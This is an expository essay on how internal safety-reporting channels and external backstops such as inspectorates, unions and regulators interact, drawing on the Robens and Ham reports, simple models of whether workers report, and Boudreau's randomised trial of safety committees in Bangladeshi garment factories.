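# When internal channels for safety concerns work, and when outside bodies must step in

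## How internal channels and external backstops are meant to work together

Employers whose work can hurt people usually ask staff to raise safety concerns inside the organisation first, because a supervisor can shut off a machine in a minute, while an inspector may be months away. But the people who hear the concern may have caused the problem, and they control the pay and prospects of whoever raised it. Many countries have therefore built two layers, internal channels and external backstops. An internal channel is any route inside the organisation for raising a concern, from a word with a manager to a letter to the board. An external backstop is a body outside the employer's control that can investigate, compel a fix or protect the person who reported. Factories and mines have had both for decades, and most of the evidence on how well they work comes from there. Companies that train the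 most capable AI models have more recently begun to set up internal channels.

The routes differ mainly in who controls them and in what they can force to happen.

| Internal channel | Who controls it | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Joint safety committee: worker and management members who inspect, hear complaints and recommend fixes | Both sides, usually in equal numbers | As a rule a discussion, sometimes a written answer; management decides on the fix |
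| Safety representative: a worker whom colleagues elect, or their union appoints, to inspect and speak for them | The workers or their union | Access to the workplace and to records, where the law grants it |
| Hotline: a telephone line or web form, often anonymous | The employer, even where a contractor answers the calls | Nothing by itself |
| Employee concerns office: staff who look into concerns outside the reporter's own chain of command | Senior management | An internal inquiry; a fix only if executives back it |
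| Board committee: directors who oversee safety | The board | Action by the chief executive and everyone below, if the directors choose to order it |

| External backstop | Who controls it | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate: officials who enforce safety law | The state | Entry, documents and the correction of a breach; in many countries a halt to dangerous work |
| Union | Its members | Bargaining, and arbitration where a contract provides for it |
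| Court or labour agency | The state | Reinstatement or compensation for a worker whom the employer punished |
| Licensing regulator: a body whose permission the employer needs in order to operate | The state | New conditions on the licence, or closure by withdrawing it |
| Outside evaluator: an independent organisation that tests products or examines safety practices | Itself, though often under contract to the company it examines | Only what the contract or a statute allows |

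A statute can change the last column a good deal. *Canada* (Bernard, 1995), a study of the country's mandatory committees, reports that joint committees only advise in most provinces. Ontario gave management 21 days to answer a committee's recommendation in writing. In the early 1990s, Quebec law let either side take a deadlocked question to the provincial safety commission for a binding decision. It also let the committee choose workers' protective equipment, which the employer then had to buy. Ontario's legislators considered letting a trained worker member of the committee stop dangerous work alone, but business objected. Under the law that passed, the trained worker and management members generally had to agree before work stopped. If they disagreed, work continued and an inspector came, although any individual could still refuse a dangerous task.

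### The internal responsibility system

The theory behind this handover from committee to inspector dates from the 1970s and is called the internal responsibility system. Under this system, the employer and workers settle most safety matters themselves, and the inspectorate acts when they fail. The theory's British source is *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), the report of a committee of inquiry led by Lord Robens.

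The committee suspected that progress had stalled. Annual deaths in factories had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s, but deaths at work showed no clear trend within the 1960s, and about 1,000 people a year were still dying. The law had grown to nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules. The members thought the amount of law was itself harmful, because it led people to see safety as "a matter of detailed rules imposed by external agencies" and to leave it to those agencies. They named apathy as the most important single reason for accidents, and explained that serious accidents are so rare in any one person's experience that hardly anyone learns from daily work to expect one.

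They thought more inspection was hopeless, given hundreds of thousands of workplaces. In the parliamentary debate on the report, recorded in UK Parliament's *safety and health at work*, a speaker cited the Chief Inspector of Factories as saying there were only 638 inspectors. They also saw little hope in more rules. In 1966, factory inspectors had watched 140 construction sites for six months. Only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents in that time involved a clear breach of regulations. The inspectors thought extra regulations would not have helped, because most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error.

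The committee concluded that primary responsibility lay with "those who create the risks and those who work with them". It called for each firm to have a written safety policy and a named director responsible for safety, and for every employer to have a legal duty to consult the workforce. It rated safety representatives above joint committees. A joint committee may need goodwill on both sides, but a representative can inspect the shop floor and talk to government inspectors even when management has doubts.

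Much of this argument depends on the committee's claim that employers and workers have a greater "natural identity of interest" over safety than over most other matters. The committee reasoned that there was therefore nothing to bargain about, and that no responsible employer would ignore a genuine problem that an inspection found. That is plausible for a missing guard rail but much less plausible when the fix is expensive or would delay production, and the committee offered little evidence on such cases. It admitted that nobody had a credible way to measure how consultation affected day-to-day safety, and that inspectors could not strictly enforce the duty to consult.

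Self-regulation still included sanctions. *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing* (Payne, 2018), a lawyer's letter to a Queensland inquiry into unpaid wages, presents the Robens model as self-auditing backed by deterrence. The passages it quotes partly support this. The Robens committee found prosecution slow and the penalties too small to matter to large firms, and it wanted to reserve criminal charges for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences. For ordinary cases, it preferred that inspectors issue notices ordering an improvement or prohibiting an activity.

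Sirrs (2015) notes in *Accidents and Apathy* that most accounts treat the Robens report as the rationale for Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. In *Reflections on Robens*, Ashton, Eves and colleagues, four former senior officials of the British inspectorate, describe one camp that credits the report with transforming safety at work and another that calls its philosophy naive. The regulations that followed the Act left an early gap because they gave the right to appoint safety representatives only to recognised trade unions (*How Real is Worker Involvement in Health and Safety?*). Walters, Nichols and colleagues (2005) report in *The role and effectiveness of safety representatives in influencing workplace health* that only about seven million of some 21 million British workers then belonged to a union, and they judge the later rules for everyone else an inadequate substitute.

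A more exact version of the idea came from Ontario, which in 1974 appointed the engineer James Ham to investigate silicosis, lung cancer and accidents among its miners. *Report of the Royal Commission on the Health and Safety of Workers in Mines* (Ham, 1976) set out a table of duties for every level of a mining company, from workman to president. Each person was to know what normal, safe conditions looked like at their level, recognise departures from them, and know who would decide on a correction and who would carry it out. Ham found that in some mines, workers and their immediate supervisors saw such departures but the company did not act on them promptly. Both groups could then lose their commitment to putting things right, and the fault might remain until an inspector found it or somebody got hurt.

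Ham placed three checks around this chain of command: government inspectors, joint committees, and a new role he called the worker-auditor. There would be one worker-auditor for roughly every 25 workers. Each would have at least five years' experience and would spend part of one shift a month examining an area of the mine and writing a brief report. The manager would add written comments, and copies would then go to the mines inspectorate and the notice board. The worker-auditor could not give orders, but a manager would find it hard to suppress a finding that the inspectorate already had, along with the manager's own reply.

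He wrote that it would be "inexcusable" to bring a problem to the joint committee or the inspectorate before the chain of command had a chance to address it. Inspectors came two to four times a year and could only take samples, so managers who relied on them to find faults were misusing them. But he did not trust the chain of command alone: "Any internal system of direct responsibility will be imperfect and requires audit".

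Ontario's Occupational Health and Safety Act, in force from 1979, built on these ideas without defining the internal responsibility system, and the two sides of the mining industry still disagree about what it requires. In a later review, the Government of Ontario's *Underground Mining and the Internal Responsibility System*, some participants wanted workers to go to their supervisor first. Others replied that such a rule silences anyone who fears reprisal or is already on bad terms with the supervisor, and reprisals came up in many presentations. Many workplaces also failed to meet the Act's requirements. A 1986 survey of more than 3,000 Ontario workplaces, which Bernard reports, found that 93 per cent of those required to have a committee had one, but only about 22 per cent of those with committees complied fully with the Act.

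Internal channels, then, need the external backstop even before they fail. Walters and colleagues list effective external inspection among the preconditions for worker representation to work at all, along with a strong legal steer, committed senior managers and outside union support. These conditions did not hold in most of their ten case studies of chemical and construction workplaces.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 starts with an outside body, a federal agency that sets standards, inspects workplaces and issues citations with fines and a deadline for correction. A worker who believes that a violation threatens physical harm can ask the agency in writing for an inspection without telling the employer first. The Act requires no joint committee, though some states do. It forbids retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other harm done to someone because they raised a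 concern, but it gives the worker only 30 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which then decides whether to sue. Britain and Canada also have inspectors, so the difference is partly one of emphasis. But Ham's design gives the company the first attempt at a fix, while the American Act lets the worker choose whether to go to the company or the agency first.

### Five stages of a resolved concern

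Ham asked every mining company to settle who detects and reports a departure from safe conditions, who makes sure that someone deals with it, how the company commits money and people to the correction, and how it checks the result. That list has no entry for what happens to the person who spoke up. With that added, resolving a concern takes five stages:

1. Someone notices the hazard. This depends on training and information, and Ontario's miners, in Ham's view, had lacked proper access to data on their working environment, on injuries and on disease.
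2. That person reports it to somebody who can act.
3. Somebody competent investigates, preferably not the manager whose decision is in question.
4. The organisation fixes the hazard and checks that the fix holds.
5. The reporter comes to no harm.

Few routes serve all five. A hotline makes reporting easier but doesn't bring about a repair. An inspector can force the repair, but coworkers may then guess, perhaps correctly, who reported the problem. A court may award compensation to a dismissed engineer years later while the original fault is still there. Harm to one reporter can also have a chilling effect, in which colleagues who saw it happen decide not to report the next hazard.

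The stages also explain why an outsider can learn so little from a raw count of reports. If each hazard draws at most one report, the number of reports equals the number of hazards multiplied by the share that staff notice and the share of noticed hazards that they report. In an invented example, a plant with 100 hazards, where staff notice 80 per cent and report 75 per cent of those, produces 60 reports. A plant with 300 hazards, where staff notice half and report a fifth of those, produces only 30. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the count alone whether a rise means more danger or more trust.

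Recorded injuries have a similar weakness. In the Ontario mines that Ham studied, the record on deaths was improving while the rate of non-fatal injuries that qualified for compensation was rising. He attributed part of the rise to some companies starting to count injuries that they used to handle by giving the worker lighter duties, and to doctors, workers and employers becoming more willing to accept a day off after an injury. At Inco, a nickel company with about half the industry's workforce, the non-fatal rate was rising significantly while deaths stayed below the industry average. Deaths are a useful cross-check because they are hard to hide or reclassify, but a single site usually has too few to show a trend. Complaints of retaliation need the same caution, since a year without any may mean either that there was no retaliation or that people were afraid to complain.

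### Dangers that break no rule

Some concerns allege that the employer is breaking a law or its own written policy. Others are about conduct that the reporter believes is dangerous but that no law or company rule forbids. The 1966 construction survey suggests that this second kind can be common, since more than four in five accidents involved no clear breach.

Outside bodies can respond more readily to a report of a breach than to a warning about a lawful danger, because a breach gives an inspector something to enforce. The person reporting a breach may also have made a protected disclosure, which is a report for which the law forbids retaliation if it meets conditions on content, recipient and belief. Where those conditions require a suspected violation, someone who warns of a lawful danger may be unprotected. Broad duties close part of the gap between the two kinds of report. The US Occupational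 Safety and Health Act, for instance, requires employers to remove recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm even where no specific standard applies, but this duty does not cover hazards that nobody in authority has recognised yet.

Ontario issued no code on miners' permissible noise exposure until July 1974, and that code was a guideline without the force of law. By the end of that year, according to Ham, 621 people from the industry had received permanent disability awards for hearing loss. A driller who complained about the noise in 1970 would have been right but would have had no exposure limit to cite.

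Ham expected the most bitter arguments in joint committees to be about whether a condition counted as a hazard at all. He recommended that the committee record the disagreement frankly and that management say openly when cost or feasibility had decided its answer. The minutes should then go to the mines inspector, who could rule on whatever the two sides referred to him.

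## What theory predicts about who reports and who stays silent

A worker who has noticed a hazard must decide whether to tell anyone. A simple model treats the decision as a comparison of expected gains and losses, in which the worker reports if

*p* × *V* > *r* × *C*

Here *p* is the chance that a report leads to a fix, *V* is what the fix is worth to the worker, *r* is the chance of retaliation and *C* is the harm retaliation would do to the worker. All four are the worker's own estimates, so a legal protection doesn't affect the decision to report if the worker hasn't heard of it.

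Suppose a worker would pay $1,000 to remove a hazard and thinks reporting it has a 30 per cent chance of getting it fixed. The worker also thinks reporting carries a 5 per cent chance of dismissal, which would cost the worker $20,000. The table starts from these invented figures and then changes one thing at a time.

| What changes | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does the worker report? |
|---|---|---|---|
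| Nothing | 30% of $1,000 = $300 | 5% of $20,000 = $1,000 | No |
| An inspectorate raises the chance of a fix to 90% | $900 | $1,000 | No |
| A confidential route cuts the chance of retaliation to 1% | $300 | $200 | Yes |
| A court makes good three-quarters of the loss | $300 | 5% of $5,000 = $250 | Yes |
| A union takes up the concern: the chance of a fix rises to 50% and that of retaliation falls to 2% | $500 | $400 | Yes |

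Even an inspectorate that almost guarantees a fix won't get this worker to speak, because *V* is so much smaller than *C*. The court can, but only if the worker is sure of winning. At even odds, a dismissal costs the worker $12,500 on average and the expected loss is $625, so the worker stays silent again. A licensing regulator or an outside evaluator, like the inspectorate, mainly changes *p*. Any of these bodies may also find the hazard without a report.

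The chilling effect raises *r*. If the worker sees a colleague lose a job over a complaint and now puts the chance of retaliation at 20 per cent, the expected loss rises to $4,000. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) cites several studies that link a greater perceived threat of retaliation to a weaker intention to report, though people who intend to report may not do so. When a concern is about lawful conduct, gaps in enforcement and legal protection keep *p* low and do not reduce *C*.

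The reporter also bears the risk alone, while everyone near the hazard shares the benefit. If 50 workers each value the fix at $1,000, one report is worth an expected $15,000 to the group, but whoever makes it faces an expected loss of $1,000, so each worker would rather someone else reported.

Reporting as a group can help. Suppose a report backed by several colleagues has an 80 per cent chance of success and a 1 per cent chance of provoking retaliation. Each worker then gains by speaking if the others speak (an expected benefit of $800 against an expected cost of $200) and loses by speaking alone ($300 against $1,000). The same people facing the same hazard could all report or all stay silent, depending on what they expect of one another.

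*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to Britain's National Health Service. Its model has two thresholds for how severe a violation is. Above the upper threshold, outsiders can verify the violation, so whoever judges the report has to accept it. Reports of violations below the lower threshold always fail. Between the two, colleagues' support can affect the outcome, and the model assumes that genuine reports tend to attract more support than malicious ones. If so, colleagues who stay silent out of fear not only withhold their support but also make an honest report look malicious.

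### Leaving instead of speaking

A worker can also quit. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1970) divided responses to a failing firm, organisation or state into exit (leaving) and voice (staying to complain and press for change). He called the attachment that keeps some people inside and complaining when they could leave loyalty.

Easily finding another job makes a worker more willing to report a hazard, but also more willing to leave without reporting it. If jobs are plentiful, so that dismissal would cost the worker from the table only $5,000, reporting has an expected gain of $300 and an expected loss of $250, for a net gain of $50. But if moving to a safer employer costs $900, leaving quietly is worth $100, because it is certain to end the worker's own exposure to a $1,000 hazard. The worker therefore leaves, and the hazard remains. Loyalty can reverse this result, since a worker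 who cares enough about the colleagues left behind to value the fix at $1,500 has an expected net gain of $200 from reporting and still only $100 from leaving.

Hirschman thought of exit and voice as a hydraulic system, in which pressure that escapes through exit no longer drives voice. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, recalls an early objection from the political theorist Brian Barry that people decide separately whether to leave and whether to speak. They can therefore complain on the way out, or stay and say nothing.

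In two later sets of formal models, one by Scott Gehlbach and one by William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder, voice depends entirely on exit, because a government listens only to citizens who are able to leave and whom it needs to keep. Clark and the Golders illustrate this with Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40 per cent of the country's stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low, and the family hardly had to ask. In a workplace, a specialist whom the employer cannot replace would have similar power, but a labourer who is easy to replace would not.

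Schoppa objects that these models assume people have already organised, and so leave out how being unable to leave affects whether they organise at all. People who can't leave have more reason to act together. He expects leaders to respond when members can leave easily and also when nobody can leave, and to respond least in between. Public schools are one of Hirschman's examples of that middle case. Once the parents who complain most have moved their children to private schools, officials may even be glad to get fewer complaints. A workplace where the most confident specialists can find other jobs and everyone else is stuck seems to be in the same position.

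Exit and voice do not always trade off, either. In East Germany in 1989, mass emigration and street protest together helped bring down the regime (Hirschman, 1993). In an earlier essay with the same title as his book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman argued that the cost of voice can turn into a benefit. Some people value speaking up in itself, so for them the left side of the inequality is above zero even when *p* is tiny. But most of this theory is about citizens and customers, and it includes no estimate of how many employees fall into each group.

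### How an inspection can expose the reporter

The table treated *r* as a fixed number, but a manager who wants silence can raise *r* with threats. The economists Chassang and Padró i Miquel model this in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019) with three players: someone with the power to intervene, someone who may be misbehaving, and a monitor who can see the misbehaviour. In a workplace these might be an inspectorate, a manager and a worker.

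A manager can deter a worker from reporting without being able to see the reports. When inspectors come only after reports, a visit proves that somebody talked, so the manager can threaten beforehand to punish the worker if an inspector comes. The manager gives up very little by making this threat, because if it works, the worker keeps quiet, no inspector comes, and the manager never has to carry it out.

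Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how strongly an inspection suggests that a worker reported. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 workers are each the only possible witness at a separate site. One in ten reports, and half of the reports lead to an inspection, so 50 of the 100 reporters see an inspector. If 5 per cent of sites without a report are also inspected, 45 of the 900 silent workers see one too. A manager whose site is inspected can then infer a 53 per cent chance (50 in 95) that the worker there reported. If 30 per cent of sites without a report are inspected, 270 silent workers see an inspector, and the chance falls to 16 per cent (50 in 320).

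Frequent unprompted inspections also weaken the manager's threat of punishment. Suppose the manager punishes the worker after every inspection, whatever prompted it. When unprompted inspections are rare, reporting raises the worker's risk of punishment from 5 to 50 per cent. When they are frequent, it raises the risk from 30 to 50 per cent, so staying silent protects the worker much less. About five in six punishments then fall on people who said nothing.

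This protection costs money, since the inspectorate makes 320 visits instead of 95. If it could afford only 95 visits, it would have to make about 80 of them to sites with no report to protect reporters equally well, and could then follow up only 15 reports in 100 instead of 50. That lowers *r* but also lowers *p*. Random visits also help less where the manager already has grounds for suspicion. If the manager thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular engineer has reported, an inspection raises it to 91 per cent in the first case and about 63 per cent in the second.

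A cheaper way to protect workers who complain is garbling, which means randomly changing some answers so that none proves who complained. Suppose a surveyor asks 1,000 workers whether their manager ignores safety rules, 100 answer yes, and a computer then changes one in five of the "no" answers to "yes" at random. The records show 280 complaints, and a manager who sees one worker's recorded "yes" can infer only a 36 per cent chance that the worker really complained. The surveyor, who knows the rate of alteration, can still calculate the true share by subtracting 20 from 28 and dividing by 0.8, which gives 10 per cent. Garbling lets an employer or regulator find a plant with a serious problem, but not identify which complaints inside the plant are real. Researchers have since tested the technique in the field.

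Richter and Kusner study what happens when an auditor keeps every report secret but organisations can see which of them it audits. They intend this to cover organisations such as AI developers, whose staff and contractors may see a danger before any outsider does. Their standard of protection limits how much an employer can learn about any one report from the whole sequence of audits, even if it knows the auditor's method and everything about the other reports. At one setting of that standard, watching the audits adds at most five percentage points to the employer's chance of correctly guessing whether a given report exists.

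The obvious method, which is to choose a target at random some of the time and otherwise audit the one with the most reports, does badly under this standard. With ten possible targets and the five-point limit, Richter and Kusner's formula requires a random choice at least 89 per cent of the time, so the auditor reaches the most-reported target at most 20 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent if every choice were random. Richter and Kusner propose adding random noise to a running count of reports for each target and auditing the target with the highest noisy count. This method rarely makes mistakes once the leading target is far enough ahead of the next one, and in simulations it clearly beat the simpler method.

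But no method that meets the standard can respond strongly to one report. Under the five-point limit, a single report can change the chance of an audit by at most ten percentage points. That is reasonable when 40 people complain about the same plant, but it leaves a lone engineer with an urgent and accurate warning well protected and with little prospect of an audit. Filing again does not solve this, because three reports from one person can triple what the employer can learn about that person.

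### Escalating penalties and a third seat at the table

Protecting the reporter does not by itself get a hazard fixed. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) discusses how hard an outside body should press the employer. It recommends an enforcement pyramid, in which the regulator starts with persuasion and escalates only when the firm fails to respond. Most cases should end at persuasion. The later steps are, in order, a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or suspension of the licence, and permanent loss of the licence.

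The intermediate steps exist because a regulator with only one drastic penalty can hardly ever use it. If the only sanction is to take a television station off the air, the station knows it will survive all but the most extraordinary offence. Similarly, an employee who expects a report to lead either to nothing or to the closure of the plant may well stay silent.

Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, reach a related result by modeling an abuser with several potential victims. When the punishment is very heavy compared with what the abuser gains, someone who has abused one victim has more reason to leave the others alone. A genuine victim then expects less corroboration and hesitates to report, so reports carry little information and abuse becomes likely. One of their remedies is a lighter punishment. The result probably applies better to bullying or harassment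 than to a faulty machine, because everyone on the shift can see the machine.

Beginning with persuasion also makes sense when the regulator and the firm will meet again. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow an example from the political scientist John Scholz, in which a factory emits sulphur:

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces every rule to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
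| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

In a single encounter, the regulator and the firm each do better by defecting, whatever the other does. They end up with 75 tons at $3 million, although cooperation would have given them 100 tons at $2 million. Over repeated encounters, the regulator can play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first, punishing evasion, and forgiving a firm that returns to cooperation.

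Repeated friendly dealings between the same people also make corruption more likely, as well as capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry. Rotating inspectors reduces that danger but breaks up the relationships on which cooperation depends. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore propose tripartism, which gives a union or public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the firm, and the same right to sue or prosecute. In their simplest case, workplace safety, a union safety representative would accompany the inspector, attend the closing meeting, receive the report and later letters, and be able to take enforcement action if the inspector wrongly did not. They note that most Australian states had recently moved in this direction.

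Such a representative could change both sides of the inequality for someone deciding whether to report. The representative can make the complaint in their own name, which makes its origin harder to trace, and the employer and inspector cannot quietly drop a promised repair. But the representative is an obvious target and may need stronger protection than other workers. Where there is no union, Ayres and Braithwaite would let workers elect a representative, but they warn that legal rights achieve little for people without a base of power or access to expert advice.

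*Tripartism* (1991), an earlier article by the same two authors, calls the case for a third party "purely theoretical" and asks for tests in practice. A critical review, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argues that the two authors underrate the subtle influence of interest groups, and a union with regulatory powers has interests beyond safety. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economies*, accepts that the pyramid needs a severe penalty at the top and that such penalties are expensive and require a capable state. *Responsive regulation*, on Braithwaite's website, lists later studies as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime. Research of that kind is about whether firms comply, so it doesn't show whether their staff become more willing to speak up.

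### Whether outside routes drain internal ones

Employers often object that if workers can easily go to an outside body, they will stop using internal channels. Hirschman's hydraulic model supports this objection. The people who would have pressed hardest inside complain elsewhere, and a manager who could have fixed the fault quickly hears of it months later from an inspector. Managers who fear outside complaints may also share less information with their staff. Ham had a similar worry about Ontario's mines and insisted that problems go through the chain of command first.

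The formal models of exit suggest the opposite if going outside works like leaving, as a threat that the employer wants to avoid. A manager who knows that an ignored complaint can reach an inspector has more reason to act on it, and staff who see this have more reason to complain internally. But the strength of the threat depends on how effective the outside body is. If Schoppa's middle zone has a counterpart here, it is a regulator that is accessible enough to attract the most determined complainants but too weak to get anything fixed.

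Ayres and Braithwaite report fieldwork in which outside inspection strengthened people inside the firm. Braithwaite watched many inspections in which a mine's safety director or a nursing home's director of nursing took the inspector aside. The manager had already raised a problem with head office, which had refused to fix it because of the cost but would pay if the inspector insisted. The manager then showed the inspector the fault and the files that documented it. One nursing home administrator said of inspectors, "Without them we'd have no power with the proprietor." These are observations rather than counts, from managers whose job was already to care about safety or standards of care. They do show that an internal channel can fail for lack of outside pressure, a possibility the hydraulic picture leaves out.

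The share of reports that go outside does not show whether an outside route damages internal reporting. For example, 100 workers at a company with no outside route might each notice a hazard, with 40 telling a manager and 60 staying silent. After an outside route opens, ten of the 40 use it instead. But 15 of the silent workers now go to a manager, because managers have become more responsive, and another 20 go outside. The internal share of reports has fallen from 100 to 60 per cent, yet 45 people now tell a manager, up from 40, and only 25 stay silent, down from 60. With different numbers, the same drop in the internal share could reflect real damage.

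To decide between the two accounts, researchers would need to open or strengthen an outside route at some workplaces but not at similar ones, preferably chosen at random. They would then compare the number of internal reports, the time taken to fix hazards, and the number of hazards that remain, as counted by someone other than the employer. Without that last measure, a fall in internal reports would be as hard to interpret as any other raw count. If internal reports fell while hazards lasted longer, the objection would be right. Trials that assign inspections at random supply part of this evidence. So do surveys that ask whistleblowers whether they told a manager first, but these surveys cannot show what people who used the outside route first would have done if it had been closed.

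## Experiments on committees, hotlines and inspections

A trial in Bangladesh's garment factories comes close to the test just described, but it strengthened outside pressure on an internal channel instead of giving workers an outside channel. Laura Boudreau ran the trial in 2017 and 2018 and reported the results in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024).

### Safety committees in Bangladeshi factories

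In 2013, the collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh killed 1,134 garment workers. The government then required a joint safety committee in every factory with 50 or more workers. Factory owners saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining and fought the rule, and more than two years passed before the government published the details. A committee has six to twelve members, half of them workers, and management appoints its president. It must meet and assess the factory's risks at least once a quarter, recommend improvements and investigate accidents. The government did little to enforce these requirements.

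Foreign buyers were under pressure too. European companies signed an agreement with unions, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which had its own complaints system for workers. Several American retailers refused to join because unions took part and the agreement bound buyers to arbitration. They instead formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose 29 members included Walmart, Target, Costco and Gap. The Alliance was an outside body whose power over factories came from its members' orders rather than from law. It suspended factories that failed one of its programmes, which lost them all 29 companies as customers. It suspended 179 factories over five and a half years.

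To enforce the committee law, the Alliance first checked that workers had freely elected the body that chooses the committee's worker members, and it often had to arrange a new election. It then checked the membership of the committee itself. Boudreau randomised what came next:

1. Two worker members and two management members attended two days of training.
2. The committee wrote an action plan with a date for each task the law requires. Several managers signed it, and the Alliance asked for revisions before approving it.
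3. For six months, the factory had to e-mail evidence within two or three days of completing each task. The Alliance followed up by phone, e-mail and occasional visits, and a factory that repeatedly sent no evidence moved closer to suspension.

Boudreau assigned 41 factories to this programme and 43 to wait until the study was over. Together they employed nearly 92,000 people. The factories did not know which group they were in, since the Alliance always introduced its programmes in batches. Her team spent a day at each factory before the programme, then returned for a day about five months and ten months after that first visit. The close monitoring had ended by the last visit. Four factories dropped out, two from each group.

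All but one of the remaining 80 factories already had a committee, at least on paper. The trial therefore compares committees under close outside enforcement with similar committees that the buyers had not yet begun to press, rather than factories with and without committees. The first visits do, however, give some indication of what committees do without outside pressure. One in ten committees had never met, and only 15 per cent had ever assessed their factory's risks. In one factory, every member was a manager. In a tenth of factories, at least one worker member said that management had offered bribes or tried to block the committee's work.

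Five months later, 56 per cent of the committees in the programme had assessed risks, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The programme's committees also met about twice a quarter instead of 1.3 times. The table gives the main effects at that point. The first three rows are in standard deviations, a measure of how much factories normally differ from one another. The last row compares the control group with the factories in the programme.

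| Outcome after about five months | All factories | Better managed | Badly managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | +0.22 | +0.36 | +0.08 |
| Safety index | +0.14 | +0.23 | +0.06 |
| Job satisfaction and mental well-being | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.27 |
| Workers who had reported a safety concern in the past four months | 5% → 7% | 4% → 11% | 6% → 4% |

The safety index combines an inspection of the production floor, progress on building repairs, and how much workers and managers knew about safety and the committee. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall gain runs from about 0.01 to 0.28, so the true effect could be close to zero or moderately large. Most of the gain came from the floor inspection, where factories in the programme did a little better on nearly every item, including machine guards and protective equipment.

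Building repairs went no faster, so committees seem to find it easier to get workers to wear gloves than to get a building reinforced. Boudreau gives two likely reasons for the lack of progress on repairs: many of the outstanding ones were expensive, and a quarter of the factories had already finished at least 90 per cent of theirs. The first reason supports the doubt about the Robens committee's claim that employers and workers naturally share the same interest in safety.

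Boudreau expected injury counts to mislead, since a stronger committee may make people readier to record injuries. She therefore compared three measures that depend on reporting to different degrees:

- The floor inspection does not depend on reporting, and it improved.
- Visits to factory clinics depend on it somewhat. In the control group, 1.1 per cent of the workforce visited each day, and the programme cut this by about 15 per cent, in the 62 factories with usable logs.
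- The official injury register depends on it most, and recorded injuries rose by 25 per cent. Minor injuries accounted for the rise, while major ones fell slightly.

Chance could easily explain the changes in the register and might explain the change in the clinics. But the pattern is what one would expect if injuries fell while reporting rose. Someone who looked only at the register might have concluded that the committees were making factories more dangerous.

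Workers' own reports of safety concerns clearly increased only in the better-managed factories. Committee minutes became about a fifth longer and dealt more with specific actions, although that estimate is imprecise. Worker members did not participate more in the meetings, so much of the extra discussion probably came from managers. There was no sign that stronger committees drew complaints away from the Alliance's helpline, an outside channel. Safety calls to it stayed at about one a month for every 9,000 workers (Boudreau 2024, online supplement), but calls were so rare that the trial could have missed a large proportional change.

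The owners had feared that committees would cost them money, but the trial found no sign of that. Wages and employment were each 1 to 2 per cent lower in the programme group than in the control group, differences well within the range of chance. The trial could reliably detect only changes of about 8 per cent in wages and 6 per cent in employment, so smaller falls in either remain possible. Productivity appeared to rise by 4 to 6 per cent when Boudreau left out a control factory that had partly shut down. That rise could also be chance, but the data rule out a fall of more than about 3.4 per cent.

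### Why the badly managed factories did not improve

In Boudreau's trial, "badly managed" means only that a factory's managers held meetings with workers about production less often than the median. Among clothing manufacturers elsewhere, firms that do well on a similar question tend to be better managed in general. A second measure, based on how workers described personnel practices, gave a similar pattern.

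If management quality made no difference, chance alone would produce a compliance gap as large as the one in the table in about one in 80 trials, and a reporting gap as large as the one there in about one in 30. For safety and job satisfaction, the figure is about one in five or six. There is therefore fairly good evidence that enforcement had less effect on committees in badly managed factories, but weaker evidence that workers there gained less safety or became less satisfied with their jobs than workers elsewhere.

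Boudreau's explanation is that a safety committee depends on a relational contract, an informal understanding that each side will keep promises no court would enforce. Workers have to believe that managers will act on what they hear, and managers have to be willing to do so. Where this understanding is missing, the committee changes little, and workers may learn from the attempt that their employer will not or cannot listen. Consistent with this account, 45 per cent of surveyed workers in the control group's badly managed factories said they would report an accident to the committee, compared with about 34 per cent in the programme's badly managed factories. Boudreau calls her evidence suggestive and says that her data are not well suited to explaining the fall in satisfaction.

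Alternatively, the programme may have made workers more aware of dangers that nobody then removed. Across all factories, it raised the share of workers who had considered leaving for safety reasons from 1.5 to 3.4 per cent, although turnover did not change. Either way, the fall in job satisfaction was temporary. By the third visit, satisfaction was level with the control group in the badly managed factories and had risen above it in the better-managed ones.

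Outside pressure on a committee worked best in factories where managers were already talking to workers. An inspectorate is presumably most worried about the other factories. A stronger committee may achieve little there on its own, so the inspectorate may have to order repairs itself.

The trial also exposed a weakness in enforcement that relies on documents. By the second visit, 36 factories had taken part in the programme. The committees at 13 of them had never assessed risks, but the Alliance's records showed that all 13 had. Boudreau's team concluded that a couple of these factories had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. The Alliance had not yet carried out on-site audits at any of the factories in the programme.

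At the third visit, three or four months after close monitoring had stopped, the gain in compliance was still about 0.21, but the gain in safety had shrunk to 0.08, which could be due to chance. Boudreau cannot tell whether the benefit was fading or the control factories were catching up. The control factories had also improved since the first visit, and most belonged to firms with several plants or knew that the programme would reach them eventually.

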